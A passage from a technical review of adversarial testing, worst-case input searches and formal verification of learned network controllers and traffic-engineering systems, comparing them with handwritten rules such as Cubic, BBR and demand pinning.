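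They instead attribute Orca's advantage to responsiveness. When capacity jumps, Orca can quadruple Cubic's window in one decision, while Cubic alone has to build it up gradually. In their plots, Orca's window rises and falls with the bursts of bandwidth, while Cubic's follows them only loosely. Large changes can't be enough without the right timing, since Illinois changed its window about five times as much as Cubic and had nearly the same largest fall. The evidence for this explanation is a comparison of plots. A direct test would be to make Orca act less often and see whether its advantage disappears.

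The trace made for LP shows how a slow reaction can go wrong. LP normally enlarges its window by about one packet per round trip, but it halves the window, or cuts it to almost nothing, when its smoothed measure of delay crosses a threshold. The agent found a way to trigger this repeatedly:

1. Bandwidth climbs to a peak and then declines, over and over.
2. LP doesn't slow down enough during each decline, so some packets stay in the queue.
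3. The leftover queue grows from cycle to cycle until the smoothed delay crosses the threshold.
4. LP cuts its window, although no packet has been lost and bandwidth may already be rising again.
5. It recovers slowly, and the next build-up of delay triggers another cut.

Orca used about 93% of the link on the same trace. But LP is designed to retreat early to leave bandwidth for other traffic, so it represents rule-based controllers poorly in a test that measures only link use. Without LP, their largest falls range from 17 to 19 points instead of 17 to 30. LP was also among the most robust of the 17 controllers in AdvNet's throughput test, which compared it with other rules on the same trace and could vary latency as well as bandwidth.

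### Retraining Orca on adversarial traces

Chen and colleagues also used their traces for adversarial training. They continued training the finished Orca model, choosing an adversarial trace with probability p each time the trace changed and an ordinary one otherwise. With p = 0.2, utilization on the adversarial trace rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and queuing delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds. Utilization was also higher than Canopy's, which was about 87% on this trace.

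On ordinary synthetic traces, the retrained Orca's utilization rose by one point, but its queuing delay rose by almost half, from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds. Users on some ordinary links would therefore wait longer for their packets. On the mobile-network traces, utilization changed by less than one point and delay by less than one millisecond.

The result also depends heavily on p.

| Share of adversarial traces, p | Utilization, random traces | Utilization, adversarial trace |
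|---|---|---|
| 0 (no retraining) | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 0.2 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 0.8 | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 34.2% | 57.2% |

At p = 0.1, Orca got worse on both kinds of trace. At p = 0.8, it handled the adversarial trace well but used only a third of the link on random ones. How much performance Orca loses on random traces at the chosen setting is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report 90.8% in this comparison and 94.7% in their main results.

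No new agent was trained against the retrained Orca, so the six-point gain shows only that Orca learned to handle a trace that an earlier agent had found.

### When the length of the path changes too

In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) came to a less favorable view of learned controllers without using an adversary. They ran three controllers trained with reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) through fixed scenarios, alongside Cubic, BBR version 3, and Vivace, which adjusts its rate by trial and error while it runs.

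In one scenario, a single sender used a link for 300 seconds. Every 10 seconds, the bandwidth changed to a random value between 1 and 100 Mbps, and the round-trip time without queueing to a random value between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Over 50 repetitions, Cubic delivered the most data, with BBR slightly behind. Sage delivered the least, and Astraea delivered less than half of what was possible. Orca also did badly, and its sending rate collapsed after a large increase in the round-trip time.

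Mazilu and colleagues trace these failures to the measurement of the shortest round trip, the same measurement that the agent in CCLab falsified. Suppose a route change lengthens a path's round trip from 20 to 120 milliseconds while the buffer is empty. A controller that still uses 20 milliseconds as its baseline treats the extra 100 as queueing delay and slows down. Its baseline is 83% too low, a larger error than Chen and colleagues allowed in their stress test. The controllers were also not trained on such changes.

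In CCLab, by contrast, the link delay stayed at 10 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues left changes in delay to future work and expected them to matter less than changes in bandwidth. The results of Mazilu and colleagues suggest otherwise for Orca, but they don't show whether the expectation holds for Canopy, which only CCLab tested.

The ranking reversed in another scenario, in which Mazilu and colleagues kept the round-trip time at 100 milliseconds and varied both the bandwidth and the random packet loss, which reached up to 5%. Cubic's sending rate stayed low because it treats every loss as a sign of congestion. BBR's rate collapsed because it slows down when losses exceed 2%, and they averaged about 2.5%. Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than in the first scenario. How robust learned controllers look therefore depends on which network conditions vary.

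A controller can also reach high utilization by taking bandwidth from other users. When the buffer was small, one Orca sender took nearly all the bandwidth from the Cubic senders sharing its link, reaching up to about 100 times their average rate. CCLab measures utilization and delay but not fairness, so this kind of aggressiveness would count in a controller's favor.

### Searching for the gap itself

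Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, trained an adversary to look for conditions in which a learned controller does badly and a rule does well. Its reward for a scenario e is

best result of any reference rule on e − learned controller's result on e

For Sage, the reference rules were Cubic, BBR and NewReno, an older rule that also reacts to loss. All four controllers ran on separate copies of the same link, with changes applied at the same moment. Ahmed and colleagues had found this synchronization too unreliable, so the system checks the copies and discards steps in which they fall out of sync. Since the best rule may fall short of the optimum, the difference between its performance and Sage's is a lower limit on Sage's gap to the optimum.

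In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Over the scenarios the adversary found, the mean gap was 63.8%, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traces. Random scenarios gave a gap of about 40%, so many of Sage's failures occur without an adversary. Sage also performed poorly when Mazilu and colleagues varied bandwidth and round-trip time at random.

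This is strong evidence against treating learned controllers as robust in general, but it doesn't show that any one rule is more robust than Sage. Sage was compared with the best of three rules in each scenario, and the best rule could differ between scenarios. AdvNet's comparisons between rules suggest that Cubic or BBR might also show a large gap in the same test.

Hè and colleagues applied the same method to Park, a learned load balancer that assigns jobs to servers of different speeds. The adversary sent a few bursts of large jobs followed by a stream of small ones. Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle. A rule that picks the server expected to finish the job soonest sent 81% of the small jobs to fast servers. Park's completion-time gap averaged 43.5% across the workloads the adversary found and 0.3% on ordinary workloads.

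When Hè and colleagues retrained Sage on difficult scenarios, its gap on ordinary traffic grew by a factor of up to 15. So they left the neural network unchanged and added simple rules that apply only in states where Sage tends to fail. Each rule checks whether measurements such as loss or delay have crossed set thresholds, then slightly raises or lowers the sending rate. The first set of rules removed 80% of the gap. The researchers then ran the adversary again on the protected controller, added its new failures to the data and relearned the rules. After three rounds, the mean gap that a fresh search could find had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%.

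## Searches for the worst valid input

Hè and colleagues could measure Sage only against the best of three rules. In traffic engineering, solvers can find the optimum, so researchers can search the inputs an operator considers valid for the one on which a policy falls furthest below the optimum. They choose the whole input at once, unlike an adversary that acts during a run.

Let X be the set of valid inputs, Q*(I) the best achievable result on input I, and Q(I) the policy's result. The search looks for

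max over I in X of [ Q*(I) − Q(I) ]

Enlarging X can raise the maximum gap but cannot lower it, so the maximum gaps of two policies are comparable only if both searches used the same X. A search that stops early gives a lower bound on the maximum.

### Demand pinning

Most studies below judge a traffic-engineering policy by the total traffic it routes without overloading any link. On a large network, a solver needs time to find the best way to split the demands. *Demand pinning*, a rule that Microsoft has used on its wide-area network, saves time by sending every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path. The solver then optimizes only the larger demands.

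*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five sites. The links from site 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 carry 100 units each, and a detour from 1 to 3 through sites 4 and 5 carries 50. The threshold is 50.

| Demand | Size | Routed by demand pinning | Routed by the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, by the detour |
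| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The small demand takes up capacity on two busy links while the detour stays empty, and the rule routes 40% less traffic than the optimum. If the small demand rises from 50 to 51, the rule no longer pins it, and the total returns to 250. A handwritten threshold can therefore make the outcome as sensitive to small changes as a thin margin in a neural network can.

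Researchers usually report the gap as a share of the network's total link capacity. In the example, that capacity is 350 units, so the gap of 100 is 29% of capacity and 40% of the traffic. The share of capacity is never larger than the share of traffic, because every unit of traffic uses at least one link. The traffic-engineering gaps below are shares of capacity unless noted otherwise.

### MetaOpt and mathematical models

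MetaOpt, the tool that Namyar and colleagues built, needs a mathematical description of both the rule and the optimum. It gives a solver one large problem whose unknowns are the demands, the rule's routing and the best routing. The solver maximizes the difference between the two routings' totals.

Stated so simply, the problem has a flaw. Suppose a single link carries 10 units and the demand is 10. The solver could make the gap as large as possible by setting the rule's traffic to zero, which the rule would never do. MetaOpt has to force the solver to use the rule's real result, and it does this with *duality*. Every linear maximization problem has a partner minimization problem whose value is never lower, and the two values meet only at the optimum. For a link of capacity 10 and a demand d, the rule maximizes its traffic f subject to f ≤ d and f ≤ 10. The partner problem minimizes p·d +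 10q, where p and q are at least zero and add up to at least 1. MetaOpt adds the equation

f = p·d + 10q

The right side is at least the lesser of d and 10, and f is at most that amount, so the solver has to set f to exactly that amount. The best routing needs no such equation because the solver already maximizes its total.

The term p·d is a product of two unknowns, which slows the solver. MetaOpt therefore restricts each demand to a few values, which for demand pinning are zero, the threshold and the maximum. On B4, a Google network with 12 sites, this changed the gap by 4% compared with the exact form. For large networks, MetaOpt also divides the sites into clusters and searches for bad demands within each cluster before searching between clusters.

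If the solver finishes the exact problem, it proves that no valid input gives a larger gap than the one it found. If the search restricts demand values, uses clusters or stops at a time limit, the result is only a lower bound on the largest gap. Namyar and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the average link capacity and capped every demand at half of that average. They also tested POP, a rule that randomly divides the demands into groups, gives each group an equal share of every link's capacity and solves each group separately.

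| Network | Sites | Largest gap found, demand pinning | Largest gap found, POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAN | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| B4 | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |

The worst inputs for demand pinning have many demands between distant sites, each just below the threshold. Each one uses capacity on many links, which could have carried several demands between neighbors instead. Requiring large demands to stay within four links of their source made the inputs more like real traffic and reduced the share of site pairs with any traffic from 54% to 12%. But the gap on Cogentco fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%.

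MetaOpt also found bad inputs for scheduling rules. One common packing rule sorts jobs by the sum of their resource demands and puts each on the first machine with room. MetaOpt found 12 jobs that fit on 4 machines but need 8 under this rule. Namyar and colleagues used the pattern to prove that for any number of machines above one, some set of jobs fits on that many machines but needs at least twice as many under the rule. MetaOpt also tested SP-PIFO, which approximates a strict priority order with a few simple queues. It found traffic for which SP-PIFO delayed the highest-priority packets three times as long as the strict order would.

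### Gradients and source code

A trained neural network is much harder than a single-threshold rule to write as a small optimization problem. *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) presents a *gray-box* analyzer, which needs some access to the target's internals but no precise model of every component. The analyzer follows gradients all the way from traffic demands to network performance, looking for inputs that widen the gap between the system's performance and the optimum. The attacks on game-playing policies also followed gradients, but their goal was to change an action. The analyzer found inputs on which a state-of-the-art learned traffic-engineering system performed six times worse than the optimum, a far larger gap than the system's designers had reported.

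Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEase*, start from a rule's source code and a mathematical model of the optimum. The model of the optimum has to be written only once for each type of problem, while engineers may change the rule often. The search has four steps:

1. A program called KLEE works through the branches in the code and produces one input for each path it can follow. In demand pinning, different paths pin different demands.
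2. Near each of these inputs, MetaEase runs the rule on 100 samples and fits a smooth function to the results, which supplies the rule's slope.
3. It estimates the slope of the optimum from duality, without solving the full problem again at every step.
4. It changes the input in the direction that widens the gap, but stays on the same path through the code so that it doesn't step across a cliff like the one between 50 and 51.

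The size of the gap a search finds depends heavily on its starting points. On Abilene, MetaEase found a gap of 21.9% for demand pinning, whereas a search from 30 random starting points found 0.5%. A search from starting points that GPT-5 suggested after reading the code found 0.2%.

In an author copy of the paper, MetaEase found gaps for demand pinning that were 63% to 100% as large as MetaOpt's on the five networks. Karimi and colleagues give a range of 91% to 451% in their conference slides, under similar time budgets. A figure above 100% means that MetaOpt had not found the worst input before time ran out. Its guarantee is therefore of little use on a large network unless the solver can finish.

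MetaEase can also analyze neural networks. Karimi and colleagues tested it on DOTE, which Perry, Frujeri and colleagues designed to route traffic using only past demands. The trained system was 99.95% accurate on its test data for Abilene. The searches could set each demand as high as twice the average link capacity.

| Search method | Largest gap found for DOTE |
|---|---|
| MetaEase | 73.1% |
| Gray-box analyzer | 71.8% |
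| Random inputs | 63.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.4% |
| Hill climbing | 58.8% |

Keeping the worst of many random inputs revealed most of the gap, so DOTE's failures in this range are easy to find, presumably because many of the allowed demands look nothing like its training data. Demand pinning also had a substantial gap, but random starting points revealed almost none of it.

### LENS and black boxes

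Some of the newest network-control systems contain language models that an operator can reach only through a remote service, with no access to weights, gradients or code. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, describe LENS, a search that only has to run its target and score the answer. It trains a second neural network, the search policy, by reinforcement learning:

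1. **Edit.** The search policy reads a valid input, such as a table of demands, and changes several entries at once.
2. **Projection.** LENS moves the edited input to the nearest valid one. If only two pairs of sites may have traffic and the edited demands are 80, 60 and 5, it sets the 5 to zero.
3. **Reward.** It runs the target and an optimal solver on this input. The gap between them is the reward.
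4. **Freezing.** After a round of search, LENS scores each entry by how much the gap depends on its current value. It freezes the entries with high scores and starts another round on the rest.

For the fourth step, let R be the current gap. LENS replaces entry i with M other valid values, one at a time, and measures the resulting gaps R(i,1) to R(i,M). The score is

R − (1/M) Σ R(i, j)

Suppose the gap is 15, and three other values for one demand would give gaps of 5, 8 and 11. The score is the gap minus their average of 8, which is 7, so LENS freezes that demand. If the alternatives for another demand give 14, 15 and 16, the score is zero and the search can keep changing it. Without freezing, a later edit can improve one demand while undoing progress on ten others. The search found gaps 1.5 to 11 times as large with freezing as without it.

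Computing each reward requires calling the target and running the solver, so LENS usually measures the gap only every k edits and reuses the last measurement in between. It measures sooner if the input has changed enough. In the test on a language-model system, measuring after every second edit made the search 1.5 times as fast and the gap 8% smaller. Measuring after every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times as fast and the gap 13% smaller.

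Alizadeh and colleagues tested LENS on two learned traffic-engineering systems for B4. LMTE encodes recent traffic, network layout and link capacities as input for a language model, then turns the model's output into traffic splits. For LMTE, they used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only the layers that encode the input. In Teal, a graph neural network proposes the splits, and an iterative procedure repairs any that would overload a link. Both systems learned from 20,000 artificial demand tables and scored above 99.5% on held-out tables.

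| Target | Largest gap, no workload limits | Largest gap, with workload limits |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

A gap is never a larger share of capacity than of traffic, so on its worst input LMTE failed to route at least 57.5% of the traffic that the optimum carried. When the inputs were limited, no demand could exceed the largest in the training data, and total demand could not exceed the largest total. The best of the simpler searches (random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing) found a gap of only about 5.5% for LMTE under these limits and about 4.3% for Teal. An operator who relied on those searches would have underestimated both systems' worst cases by more than half.

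The third target, LLMCoSolver, is a language model that Alizadeh and colleagues trained on 500,000 random problems to allocate GPUs. A cluster has 200 GPUs, each job needs between 1 and 40 of them and adds a known amount of throughput, and the solver chooses which jobs to run. On the test set, its throughput was never more than 4 units below the optimum. LENS found inputs where it was more than 100 units below, even though the search had to stay close to the training data.

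LENS also matched MetaOpt's gap of 13.2% on demand pinning, using the same B4 network, threshold and cap on demands. It took longer than MetaOpt but didn't need a model of the rule. The gap LENS found was 3.75 times the one MetaEase found in the same time. This is hard to reconcile with Karimi and colleagues' own tests, in which MetaEase reached 91% or 100% of MetaOpt's gap on B4. Their tests allowed larger demands and more paths, which may explain some of the difference.

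The agreement with MetaOpt is evidence that LENS can find a worst case when one is known. It doesn't prove that LENS found the worst case for LMTE or Teal, where the search landscape is different and there is no exact answer to check against. The gaps in the table for those two systems are therefore lower bounds on their worst-case gaps.

### Valid inputs and small changes

An attack on an observation gives the target a false reading that must stay within a set distance of the true one. In these searches, the target receives the actual input, and there is no true reading for it to stay close to. LENS starts from a valid input, but after many edits the result may have little in common with it. A gap of 15.4% therefore means that LMTE routes much less traffic than it could on at least one allowed demand table. It does not show that LMTE is overly sensitive to small changes.

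The limits determine how unusual that table can be. The training tables came from a *gravity model*, in which the traffic between two sites is proportional to the product of their sizes, so the largest demands connect the largest sites. The limits on LMTE cap each demand and the total, but they don't preserve this pattern. Two small sites may exchange as much traffic as the two largest ever did in training, and a few pairs may account for most of the total. The gravity model would not produce such a table, but an operator might see one during a large backup or after moving a service to another site.

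The limit for LLMCoSolver is closer to the usual idea of a small change because it restricts the distance from a training example. Still, the search may change many jobs slightly at once, and the gap is measured on the changed set of jobs. Alizadeh and colleagues don't compare it with the gap on the nearest training example, a comparison that would show how much the change increased the gap.

No ordinary user controls every demand in a network or every job in a queue, so these inputs, like the deleted dependencies in ROCO, are more useful to an engineer testing a system than to an attacker.

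### Is the rule's worst gap smaller?

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is in Karimi and colleagues' tests of MetaEase on Abilene, which allowed demands of up to twice the average link capacity. The largest gap was 73.1% for DOTE and about 22% for demand pinning. MetaOpt's gap for demand pinning was at most about a tenth larger than MetaEase's, so MetaEase is unlikely to have missed an input bad enough to explain the difference.

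However, DOTE is designed to use past demands, while demand pinning reads the current ones, so some of DOTE's loss may come from having less information. Demand pinning also passes every large demand to an exact solver, which makes it a strong comparator but slower than a single pass through a neural network.

On B4, whether the learned systems had larger gaps than the rules depended on the workload limits. With no limits, LMTE and Teal had gaps of 57.5% and 64.7%, several times the 13.2% for demand pinning under its cap. With limits from the training data, LMTE's gap was 15.4%, slightly above demand pinning's, and Teal's was 9.4%, below it. POP's gap was 17.9%, larger than either learned system's gap under those limits. But the cap for the rules was half the average link capacity, and the learned systems' limits came from artificial training data, so the three sets of valid inputs differ.

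Demand pinning's gap also changes with the limits. It was 13.2% on B4 under MetaOpt's cap and about 21% in the MetaEase tests, which allowed more paths and demands four times as large. This spread is much wider than the difference between LMTE's gap under limits and demand pinning's, so these experiments don't show which gap is larger. Running LENS on demand pinning with exactly the limits that Alizadeh and colleagues used for LMTE and Teal could settle the question fairly easily.

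Alizadeh and colleagues did not test a rule on the GPU problem either, but simple arithmetic gives a guarantee for one such rule. MetaEase's test problems include a greedy rule that sorts jobs by value per unit of resource, here throughput per GPU, and starts them in that order. When the next job first fails to fit, at least 161 of the 200 GPUs are busy, because no job needs more than 40. The busy GPUs are running the most productive jobs, so filling the other 39 could raise throughput by a factor of at most 200/161. The rule therefore reaches at least 80.5% of the optimum. LLMCoSolver has no such guarantee. It is unclear whether its gap of 100 units exceeds the rule's worst loss, because Alizadeh and colleagues report the gap in units of throughput and not as a share of the optimum.

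### Using hard inputs to design better rules

The bad inputs for demand pinning shared a pattern, which Namyar and colleagues used to change the rule so that it pins a small demand only if its shortest path is also short. With a threshold of 1% of the average link capacity and a path limit of four links, the largest gap they could find was 12.5 times smaller than for the original rule. Running demand pinning and POP together and keeping the better result helped much less. MetaOpt found inputs that were bad for both, and the gap on Cogentco shrank by only 6%.

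Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, automate this kind of repair for rules that a language model writes as short programs. In earlier systems of this type, such as EoH and ReEvo, the language model proposes and combines rules, and a fixed set of training problems decides which survive. The surviving rules can be badly suited to anything else. RAISE adds a search for hard problems:

1. The language model writes new rules and variations on the best existing ones.
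2. Every five generations, a separate search looks for a distribution of job or item sizes on which the current best rule does badly. It describes each distribution with 18 numbers and involves no language model.
3. The search keeps the distribution within a distance ε of one of the training problems, where distance is the mean difference in the share of items of each size.
4. RAISE adds the hardest problem to the training set and scores all the rules again.

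With 100 possible item sizes, even an ε of 0.002 lets the search change the sizes of up to a tenth of the items.

Liu and colleagues' main test was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the rule must put each in a bin without knowing what comes next. Placing jobs on identical machines is a similar problem. *Waste* is the percentage of bins used beyond a calculated minimum. The handwritten best-fit rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. Every other method except EoH-S trained on five problems from one family of distributions. The figures below are averages over five other families, with 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200.

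| Rule | Average waste |
|---|---|
| EoH | 4.78% |
| ReEvo | 3.79% |
| Best fit (handwritten) | 1.95% |
| EoH-S, trained on 128 varied problems | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.93% |

The rules that the language model wrote without hard problems wasted at least about twice as much as best fit. RAISE repaired most of this weakness, but it clearly beat the handwritten rule at only one of the four settings of ε. At that setting, it also beat best fit in 9 of 12 combinations of item count and bin capacity, with average waste of 1.95% against 2.10%. Best fit won the other three, all with only 1,000 items. Liu and colleagues describe earlier methods as degrading by a factor of up to 19, but this figure compares EoH's waste of 5.30% on one distribution with 0.27% for a RAISE rule, and doesn't measure how much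 EoH worsened when the distribution changed.

Removing the search for hard problems raised RAISE's average waste from 1.95% to 3.60%, so the search seems to provide most of the benefit. The role of the distance limit is less clear. Waste was 2.01% when Liu and colleagues removed the check on distance, but 5.96% when they skipped the step that moves a distant problem back to the limit. They attribute the second result to rules that adapted to extreme problems at the expense of ordinary ones. But both changes should let in more distant problems, so this doesn't explain why the second raised waste so much more.

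In online job-shop scheduling, a rule assigns jobs with uncertain durations to machines as the jobs arrive. The rules from EoH performed well on unfamiliar distributions even though EoH used no hard problems. Their makespan was 9% to 10% shorter than that of a rule that runs the shortest job first, and RAISE shortened it by a further 0.1% with 10 machines and 1.2% with 20. For vehicle routing, RAISE did slightly better than EoH with 5 and 10 vehicles and slightly worse with 15.

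All these tests used fixed families of distributions. Liu and colleagues did not run a new search against the finished rules, so the size of the remaining gap within the distance RAISE trained on is unknown.

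## Formal proofs about learned policies

A search can miss bad inputs, as the searches of demand pinning from random starting points did, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated range. MetaOpt gives such a proof for a rule when its solver finishes, and *neural-network verification* does the same for trained networks. An engineer supplies the network, a range of inputs and a property the output should have. The verifier then proves that the property holds throughout the range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

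### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny congestion controller reads one number x, the latest change in delay, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

It sends at 2 − h₁ − h₂ Mbps, so it slows down when delay changes in either direction.

The check that takes the least compute, *interval bound propagation*, passes the whole input range through the network at once. Each neuron's output must lie between 0 and 1, so the rate must lie between 0 and 2.

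| Property | Result from the bounds | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Rate never falls below 0 | Proved | Holds |
| Rate never falls below 0.5 | Undecided | Holds |
| Rate never falls below 1.5 | Undecided | Fails: the rate is 1 when x = 1 |

The bounds are loose because they treat the two neurons as independent. The rate could be 0 only if both output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tighter methods, such as the straight-line limits in the FGGM attack, reduce the errors but don't remove them.

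An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and the rate is 2 − x. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and the rate is 2 + x. The rate is at least 1 either way, which settles the second property. But each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, or about 280 trillion for 48 neurons. Solvers can usually discard many cases together, but no known method is fast on every network.

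Working backward from a violation can avoid some of this work. A rate below 0.5 requires h₁ + h₂ to exceed 1.5. Neither neuron can exceed 1, so both must exceed 0.5, which requires x to be both above 0.5 and below −0.5. No such x exists, so the property holds.

### What whiRL checked in 2021

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied verification to three learned policies: DeepRM, the congestion controller Aurora, and Pensieve, which picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video. The paper's tool, whiRL, could also check several decisions in a row.

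To check k decisions, whiRL joins k copies of the neural network into one larger network and limits how the input may change from one copy to the next. Aurora, for example, reads three statistics for each of its last ten steps. In the next copy's input, the nine most recent of those steps must reappear one place further back. The solver chooses the statistics for the newest step, which would otherwise depend on conditions on the computer network. To test whether Aurora "eventually" speeds up, whiRL looks for a loop of states in which Aurora never speeds up.

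| Policy | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, does not keep the same rate forever | No violation found up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually speeds up | Violated: can slow to the minimum rate and stay there |
| Aurora | When losses are high but delay is low, slows down at once | Violated: can keep its rate |
| Aurora | When losses stay high and delay low, eventually slows down | No violation found up to 8 steps |
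| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, leaves the lowest resolution | Violated in videos of 12 to 36 seconds |
| Pensieve | When downloads are slow, does not stay at a high resolution | No violation found up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | With free capacity and five small jobs waiting, starts one | Proved |
| DeepRM | With no free capacity, waits | Violated for both small and large jobs |

Eliyahu and colleagues also tested DeepRM with one large job and an idle cluster, but their paper gives contradictory results for that case. They suspect Pensieve passed only the second test because its training reward heavily penalized video interruptions.

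The results apply to modified versions of the policies. The verifier could not handle Aurora's original neurons, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM always take the highest-scoring action instead of sampling from their output probabilities.

Verification time rose quickly with the number of steps checked. The test of whether Aurora eventually slows down took seconds for three steps and hours for eight, and at nine steps it hit the 24-hour limit. A completed check of eight steps does not show what can happen over nine.

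### From a few steps to endless runs

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) closed part of this gap with *k-induction*. Their version of whiRL looks for any k consecutive states in which the desired action never happens, whatever came before them. If no such sequence exists, no run, even an endless one, can go k steps without the action. With k = 5, they proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora eventually slows down whenever losses stay high.

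Amir and colleagues also proved that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions, the property for which Eliyahu and colleagues had found a counterexample. The two results can't both be right for the same network and the same formulation. Amir and colleagues don't explain the conflict, but a difference in the trained weights could account for it, since each proof applies to only one set of weights. When they trained several copies of Aurora to similar rewards, the patterns of packet loss under which the copies failed to slow down differed from copy to copy.

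For DeepRM, they proved more generally that when all five queue slots hold identical jobs of either size tested, the network always ranks scheduling the job in slot 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. The failures on a full cluster are therefore its normal behavior. RLScheduler was designed to avoid this kind of dependence on queue position.

The violation may do little harm, however. DeepRM's original simulator never starts a job before it fits, so the harm would come mainly from booking a long job into space that shorter jobs could have used later. The proof covers the network's choice but not this harm.

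### Can a user gain by exaggerating?

Decima is harder to verify than these policies because it passes information repeatedly along the links of each job graph. Written out as an ordinary network, it has 140 layers and thousands of neurons. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built a verifier for it called vegas, which alternates between forward bounds and the backward reasoning described above. With five jobs in the queue, forward bounds followed by an exact solver settled 26 of 66 cases within an hour each. Adding the backward reasoning raised this to 49.

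Wu and colleagues tested whether users can make Decima pick a job next by exaggerating the job's size. The user may multiply the number of tasks and the total duration of each runnable stage by up to 20, provided the average task doesn't get shorter. The property holds if Decima still doesn't pick that job next. The researchers chose difficult states, in which the job's score was already close to that of the job Decima picked.

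Of 298 cases, vegas proved 257 and found counterexamples in 20. Most of the others remained undecided, although the published counts add up to slightly more than 298. Decima therefore usually resists this kind of lie, while first come, first served always does because it ignores the declared size.

The 257 proofs cover only larger declarations on a fixed job graph, so they don't rule out the stage-splitting trick against Decima, which makes a stage smaller and changes the graph. The proofs also start from particular queues, so a different set of waiting jobs needs a new proof.

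Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, let the starting state vary too. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same policy π, one reading x and the other x + s. For robustness, it checks that

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d

for every x in the operating range and every s whose entries are at most ε in size. It breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether one copy of Pensieve can choose its lowest bitrate, 300 kilobits per second, while the other chooses the highest, 4.3 megabits. It can also check directions, for example that a higher loss rate never makes a congestion controller send faster. Zangooei and colleagues applied it to Pensieve, Aurora and a wireless resource allocator. They found counterexamples that would matter in operation, but also ran into the solvers' limits.

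This formula suits actions with a natural order, such as bitrates. A job scheduler's actions are queue slots, and slot 6 is no closer to slot 7 than to slot 1 in any useful sense. A similar property for a scheduler would have to compare the chosen jobs rather than their slot numbers.

### Adding the verifier to training

All these tools test a finished network, so an engineer who finds a violation still has to repair it. Canopy runs a verifier during training instead. Yang and colleagues developed the method on Orca. They trained one model for good use of the link and another for resistance to noise:

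- **Use of the link.** If queuing delay has stayed in the top quarter of its normalized range, the window must not grow. If it has stayed in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink.
- **Resistance to noise.** An error of up to 5% in the delay reading must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier replaces the delay reading with a range and leaves the other measurements at their observed values. It passes the range through the network and Orca's formula to get lower and upper bounds on the window. It then returns the share of the output range that satisfies the property, because an early network nearly always fails and a pass-or-fail result would provide little training signal.

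Suppose delay is high, so the window must not grow, and the bounds allow a change between −30 and +10 packets. Three quarters of that range is acceptable, so the verifier's score is 0.75. Training then maximizes

(1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × the verifier's score

With λ = 0.25 and a usual reward of 0.6, the combined reward is 0.45 + 0.19, about 0.64. The network can raise it by performing better on the observed traffic or by bringing more of the range within the limits. The verifier divides the delay range into five parts and checks each separately to tighten the bounds.

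The verifier certified many more steps for C3, the 2024 version, than for Orca. A step is certified if the verifier proved the property for the whole range of delays.

| Property | Certified steps, C3 | Compared with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window does not grow when delay is high | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| Window does not shrink when delay is low | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Noise changes the window by at most 1% | 44–70% | Orca: under 5% |

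Yang and colleagues improved the controller's behavior without guaranteeing it on every step. A missing certificate doesn't prove a violation, because the bounds are loose. Some of the advantage over Orca may also come from training a network whose output is easier to bound. But tests with actual noise support the result. Random errors of up to 5% cut Orca's utilization by as much as 18%, and C3's by at most 2%. Canopy also lost little utilization in CCLab's attacks.

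On ordinary traces, the model trained for good use of the link had 95th-percentile queuing delays 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. The main loss in performance was on mobile-network traces with large buffers, where utilization was 7.5% lower. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42% but reduced utilization by another 10%. Training took almost five times as long as Orca's.

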